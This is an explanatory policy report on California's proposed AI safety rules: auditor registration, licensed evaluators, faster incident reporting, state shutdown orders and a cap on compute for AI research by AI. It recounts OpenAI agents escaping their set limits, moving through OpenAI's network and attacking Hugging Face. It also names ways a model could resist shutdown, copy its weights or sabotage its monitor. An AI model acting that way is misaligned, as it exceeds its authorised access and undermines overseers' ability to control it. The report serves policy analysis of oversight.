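AB 1405 regulates how auditors behave in "covered AI audits", which check the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering.

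Checking whether OpenAI had followed its California framework would probably count as a covered audit, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus might not count, because the test examines the model rather than the company's controls. An organisation such as METR might therefore have to register for only some of its work.

A registered auditor can't check its own work. It also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material part in the work under audit. Its report must list the problems it found and anything it couldn't examine. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond, and can refer the case to the Attorney General.

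The audit rules have two notable weaknesses. The audit report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or the public. The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit also became much weaker as the bill moved through the Legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final text only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

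### The September order and the November report

On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch". The order directed agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. It also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

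The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that the state published on 18 November, two days after the Attorney General sued OpenAI. The Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with Cal OES and four experts. They were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Nelson ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Reich once advised the federal government's AI safety institute.

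The table compares the main recommendations with what SB 53 requires now. It draws on the press release, a CalMatters news report, and *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* by Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan and wants California to go further.

| Subject | Duty under SB 53 | Proposed duty or power | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards | A company can comply with a lax framework |
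| Outside assessment | Optional, but a large developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | State-licensed evaluators check companies during training, development and deployment | The state relies on companies' own accounts |
| Incident reports | 15 days, and usually only after someone has come to harm | 48 hours for most reports, and any loss of control counts | Most of the 2026 escapes probably weren't reportable |
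| Whistleblowers | Employees in certain safety roles have protection | Contractors and former employees have it too | A contractor who finds a hazard can lose the work for reporting it |
| Ability to shut down | No express duty | A tested shutdown plan that an evaluator has checked | Nobody has to prove that they can stop a model |
| Shutdown orders | No state power | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | SB 53 offers only penalties after the event |
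| AI that builds AI | A plan for managing internal use, and confidential risk summaries | Quarterly figures on computing power, and a state power to set a cap | The state can't see how far automation has gone |

The November report would also change which companies are in the upper tier. The auditing nonprofit AVERI, quoted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), says heavy investment in AI research would be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would include a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and trained a frontier model but sold nothing. Such a laboratory currently doesn't have to publish a framework unless its affiliates earn enough.

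Like SB 53, the report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's safety. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test models for those harms too, according to CalMatters.

### Common standards, checked by outsiders

The first recommendation would stop companies from deciding for themselves what level of safety is enough. The press release says the standards would apply to "all AI companies", but Wiblin describes them as binding on every large frontier developer. His version seems more plausible, since a start-up that sells scheduling software doesn't need a plan to contain a runaway model.

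The American Enterprise Institute's argument against prescriptive rules applies here, because a standard that suits the models of 2027 may be useless two years later. The state could reduce that problem by putting the general duty in a statute and letting an agency update the details. Under SB 53, by contrast, only the Legislature can change the definitions. The report also refers to national and international standards, so California wouldn't have to write every standard itself.

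Licensed evaluators would then check whether companies met the standards. According to Wiblin, they would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their unredacted findings. A company would have to prove that it complied, and if it couldn't, a court could bar it from developing models further until it did.

Moving the burden of proof would make a big difference. Suppose a company promised to test a model for biological risks but has no record of the test. Today the Attorney General would have to discover and prove that the company broke its promise. Under the proposal, the missing record would count against the company, and an evaluator could report it while the model was still in training.

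Illinois already requires third-party evaluation. If California adopted the November plan, it would require this too, and would probably go further than Illinois because evaluators would work inside companies throughout development.

Auditors may not be independent of the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. The pressure could be strong because there are few frontier developers, and an evaluator with five clients that pay equally would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

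The November report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, which would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. The state would also license evaluators and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report excellent but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects evaluators and who pays them. Those two decisions will largely determine whether the system works, because licensing will do little about the pressure that Saurous described if companies still select and pay their own evaluators.

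There may also be too few evaluators. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance objected to mandatory audits in general, saying the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. An Assembly committee replied that many auditing firms already existed, largely because a 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools. But checking a hiring tool for racial bias takes very different skills from finding out whether a frontier model would sabotage its own monitor. AB 1405 has since supplied some rules of conduct, though Wiblin, who favours mandatory evaluation, agrees that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

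A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is manageable for tests at release. If five companies each release four models a year, and each model needs six evaluators for two months, the work takes 240 person-months, or 20 people for a year. Continuous oversight of training would need several times as many people. They would all need rare skills, and the companies they check would be trying to hire them. The state could start with the most dangerous activities and expand later. AVERI would start with companies' progress towards AI that builds its own successors.

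### Faster reports and wider protection for staff

California's reporting deadline is currently longer than the 72 hours allowed by New York's RAISE Act, and a 48-hour deadline would make it shorter. The wider reporting trigger matters more, because a shorter deadline makes no difference if a company doesn't have to report an escape.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the two changes would work together. OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its agents were responsible, so the proposed rule would have required a report by 22 July. That deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Reporting the earlier warnings could have been far more useful. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to agents that were communicating and moving through OpenAI's network. If the new law counted that as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 29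 June, nine days before the agents were back on the internet.

Whether the June warning would count depends on how the law is drafted. The agents were outside the limits OpenAI had set, but they hadn't yet broken into another organisation. A law limited to escapes from the company's network would not have covered the warning, while one that covered every breach of an agent's instructions would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Bullock thought the incident reporting proposals looked very close to what he would have recommended, but he warned that a lot depends on the exact wording.

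If California shortened the reporting deadline to two days, the first report could be as short as the one SB 53 requires now, with a duty to add the cause and the harm later. Companies would then not need to investigate an incident within two days, which they may say they can't do. SB 53 currently makes such updates optional, so a faster deadline without a duty to update could give the state more reports but less information in each.

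The whistleblower proposal would protect contractors and former employees. A contractor who found a hazard while testing a model could report it without losing the contract in retaliation. A company might retaliate against former employees by suing them or trying to take back their shares. CalMatters doesn't mention a similar extension for current employees outside safety roles, so a product engineer who saw the same hazard might still need to point to a breach of the law to be protected.

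### Shutting a model down

The "kill switch" is two proposals. The first would require companies to be able to stop their own models. Each company would need a plan for doing so that it had tested and an independent evaluator had checked. According to Wiblin, companies would also have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider gaining access to the controls.

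Shutting down a model is difficult because thousands of copies may be running across several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. To stop an agent that has escaped, staff also need to cancel the passwords it has stolen and find any programs it has left on other people's computers. A company that has never practised this could easily discover in an emergency that it had missed something.

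The second proposal would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown if danger was imminent and the company wasn't already acting. Currently, the Attorney General can ask a court for an order under older laws, as he has in the case against OpenAI, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model.

The main danger is that officials could wrongly shut down a popular model, and hospitals, banks and software companies that relied on it could lose a service without warning. Such mistakes would be common if officials had to judge every escape. Suppose 100 agents escape in a year and only one is about to do serious harm. If officials misjudge 5% of the other 99, they would order about five needless shutdowns for one that was necessary.

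Limiting the power to cases where the company isn't acting would greatly reduce this problem. If companies had already contained 90 of those 99 harmless escapes, officials would judge only nine, and at the same error rate they would order a needless shutdown about once every two years. Officials could also limit the order to the activity causing the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the state could have stopped them without affecting customers.

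Companies might challenge a shutdown order by arguing that it deprived them of property without due process. A prompt hearing before a judge would be a good safeguard, and it needn't delay the shutdown. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt dangerous mining at once, partly because mine operators could get a quick hearing afterwards. A judge reviewing an AI shutdown would need technical advice within days, so the state would have to arrange for independent experts in advance.

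A shutdown order also helps only if the state knows whom to send it to. In July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. A shutdown power would have been useless during those four days. A company also could not obey an order to shut down an open-weight model that thousands of strangers had already downloaded. Monitoring and fast reporting would therefore probably prevent more harm than shutdown orders, although the orders have received more attention.

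### Limits on AI that builds AI

The most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The worry is that each model could build a more capable one faster than people could check it. Ziosi and her co-authors also say in their Carnegie report that California will need to respond to this possibility.

Companies would have to report to the state every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used for AI research done by AI. If the state judged the risk had become unacceptable, it could cap that share. Bullock described this as "banning" recursive self-improvement, but Wiblin and the press release describe a power the state might never use.

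A cap on the share of computation that a company uses for AI research by AI would still let the amount grow as the company added chips. Suppose a company has 1 million chips and uses 300,000 of them for this research. A cap of 20% would cut that to 200,000. If the company then doubled its total to 2 million chips, the same cap would allow it to use 400,000, more than it used before the cap. A limit on the total amount of computation would avoid this, though the state would have to keep revising it as chips improved.

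Defining the activity is even harder. An agent that invents a new training method is clearly doing AI research, but an agent that fixes a bug in the company's software might also speed up the next training run. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to avoid the cap. Evaluators with access to a company's records could check some of these labels, which is another reason to get the auditing system working first.

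A cap could also slow safety research. Companies use AI to find flaws in models and to monitor other agents, and this work may become more important as models improve. Legislators could exempt it, but companies could then label other work to fit any exemption. Legislators would also have to weigh the risk that developers outside California's reach would overtake those that complied with the cap.

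The quarterly figures seem worth having even if the state never sets a cap. Officials would need them to judge when a cap was necessary, because they would show whether the share was 5% or 50% and how fast it was growing.

### Can the state afford it and do it well?

The agency estimated that a registry alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Setting standards, licensing evaluators and keeping a team ready for emergencies would cost more and need far more staff than the two positions proposed for Cal OES in the 2026–27 budget.

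Developers could pay for much of this through licence fees or charges, and the sums are small next to what they spend on training. The November report recommends a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to oversight. A 5% surcharge on a $10 million audit would raise $500,000. It would also slightly widen the price gap between thorough audits and cheap ones, which seems like the wrong incentive.

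Money alone won't supply the expertise, a concern OpenAI raised when it objected to state rules in 2025. Licensed evaluators could do much of the ordinary technical work, and the state could ask federal experts for help with questions about weapons. But officials would still have to set the standards, judge whether an evaluator was competent, and decide whether an emergency was real. The agency would need someone available at any hour who could understand a warning without relying on the company that caused it. Wiblin wants the state to start hiring now because finding these people will take time.

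Companies could also fight the new rules in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules violate due process or free speech, or reach too far beyond California's borders. A federal law could override the rules, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

### How companies have reacted

Anthropic welcomed the November report in general terms. Its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. The quoted statement doesn't endorse every recommendation or mention shutdown orders or a cap on computing power. Cuéllar's support for outside evaluation isn't new, since he helped lead the 2025 working group whose ideas shaped SB 53.

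OpenAI had taken a position on some of these issues before the report came out. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI backs stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. It also says government should help pace AI development by changing companies' incentives and making companies easier to monitor. That could be compatible with quarterly figures on computing power, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to accepting a limit that California sets. OpenAI had also asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, though its requests were narrower than the November plan.

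Both companies' chief executives have called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, so mandatory evaluation may meet less resistance than it would have in 2025. The companies could still disagree with the state over the details. OpenAI's programme for embedded assessors restricts whom some of them can talk to, while California's evaluators would have full access. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 would presumably oppose these duties too, since they are much heavier.

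The Governor's Office published a long list of praise the day after the report came out. The list includes only supporters, many of whom work on AI safety or auditing, so it is little help in predicting how much opposition the bills will face.

### Where the plans stood on 2 December 2026

On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The article mentions two relevant proposals. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the "pacing" of AI development, which CalMatters calls the first of its kind. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed a bill that would set safety standards and require evaluations. This would move his voluntary scheme much closer to a licensing system for evaluators.

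Legislators couldn't introduce new bills until the new Legislature met on 7 December, so neither proposal had been formally introduced. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and won't be in the Legislature to help. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress.

Newsom also said he would issue another executive order in the week of 7 December. It would let agencies start the administrative work for laws he expects to pass within a few months. Agencies could, for instance, draft job descriptions or study possible standards. The order couldn't extend SB 53's duties, because that takes a vote of the Legislature.

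Supporters of the plan care a great deal about timing. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as summer 2027. That forecast is contested, but if he is right, an ordinary bill would come too late.

| Route | Votes needed in each house | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | A simple majority | January 2028 |
| Urgency measure | Two-thirds | The day the governor signs it |
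| Special session | A simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

The state constitution delays a law from a special session until the 91st day after the session ends, unless legislators pass it as an urgency measure. If a special session ended on 28 February 2027, an ordinary bill from it would take effect on 30 May. Wiblin's account is therefore more accurate than CalMatters' report that such a law would take effect immediately.

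An urgency measure is quicker but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass one without Republicans if few of their own members objected. SB 53 got 29 votes in the Senate in 2025, two more than an urgency measure needs. A bill that let officials shut down models or cap research would probably lose some of those votes. The constitution also bars urgency measures from creating an office or changing an existing office's duties, which could be an obstacle to a bill that gave officials new powers.

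Newsom said he would ideally like the laws to pass in a special session, which only the governor can call. But he leaves office in January, and according to CalMatters, his successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely to decide whether to call one. Becerra's spokesperson didn't immediately respond when CalMatters asked about it.

Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and "real shutdown authority". He called the November report a starting point and said he would "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". His list leaves out the cap on AI research by AI, the part of the plan Wiblin most wants to keep. It also doesn't mention whistleblowers, although protecting contractors would cost the state little and wouldn't require it to judge whether any model is safe.
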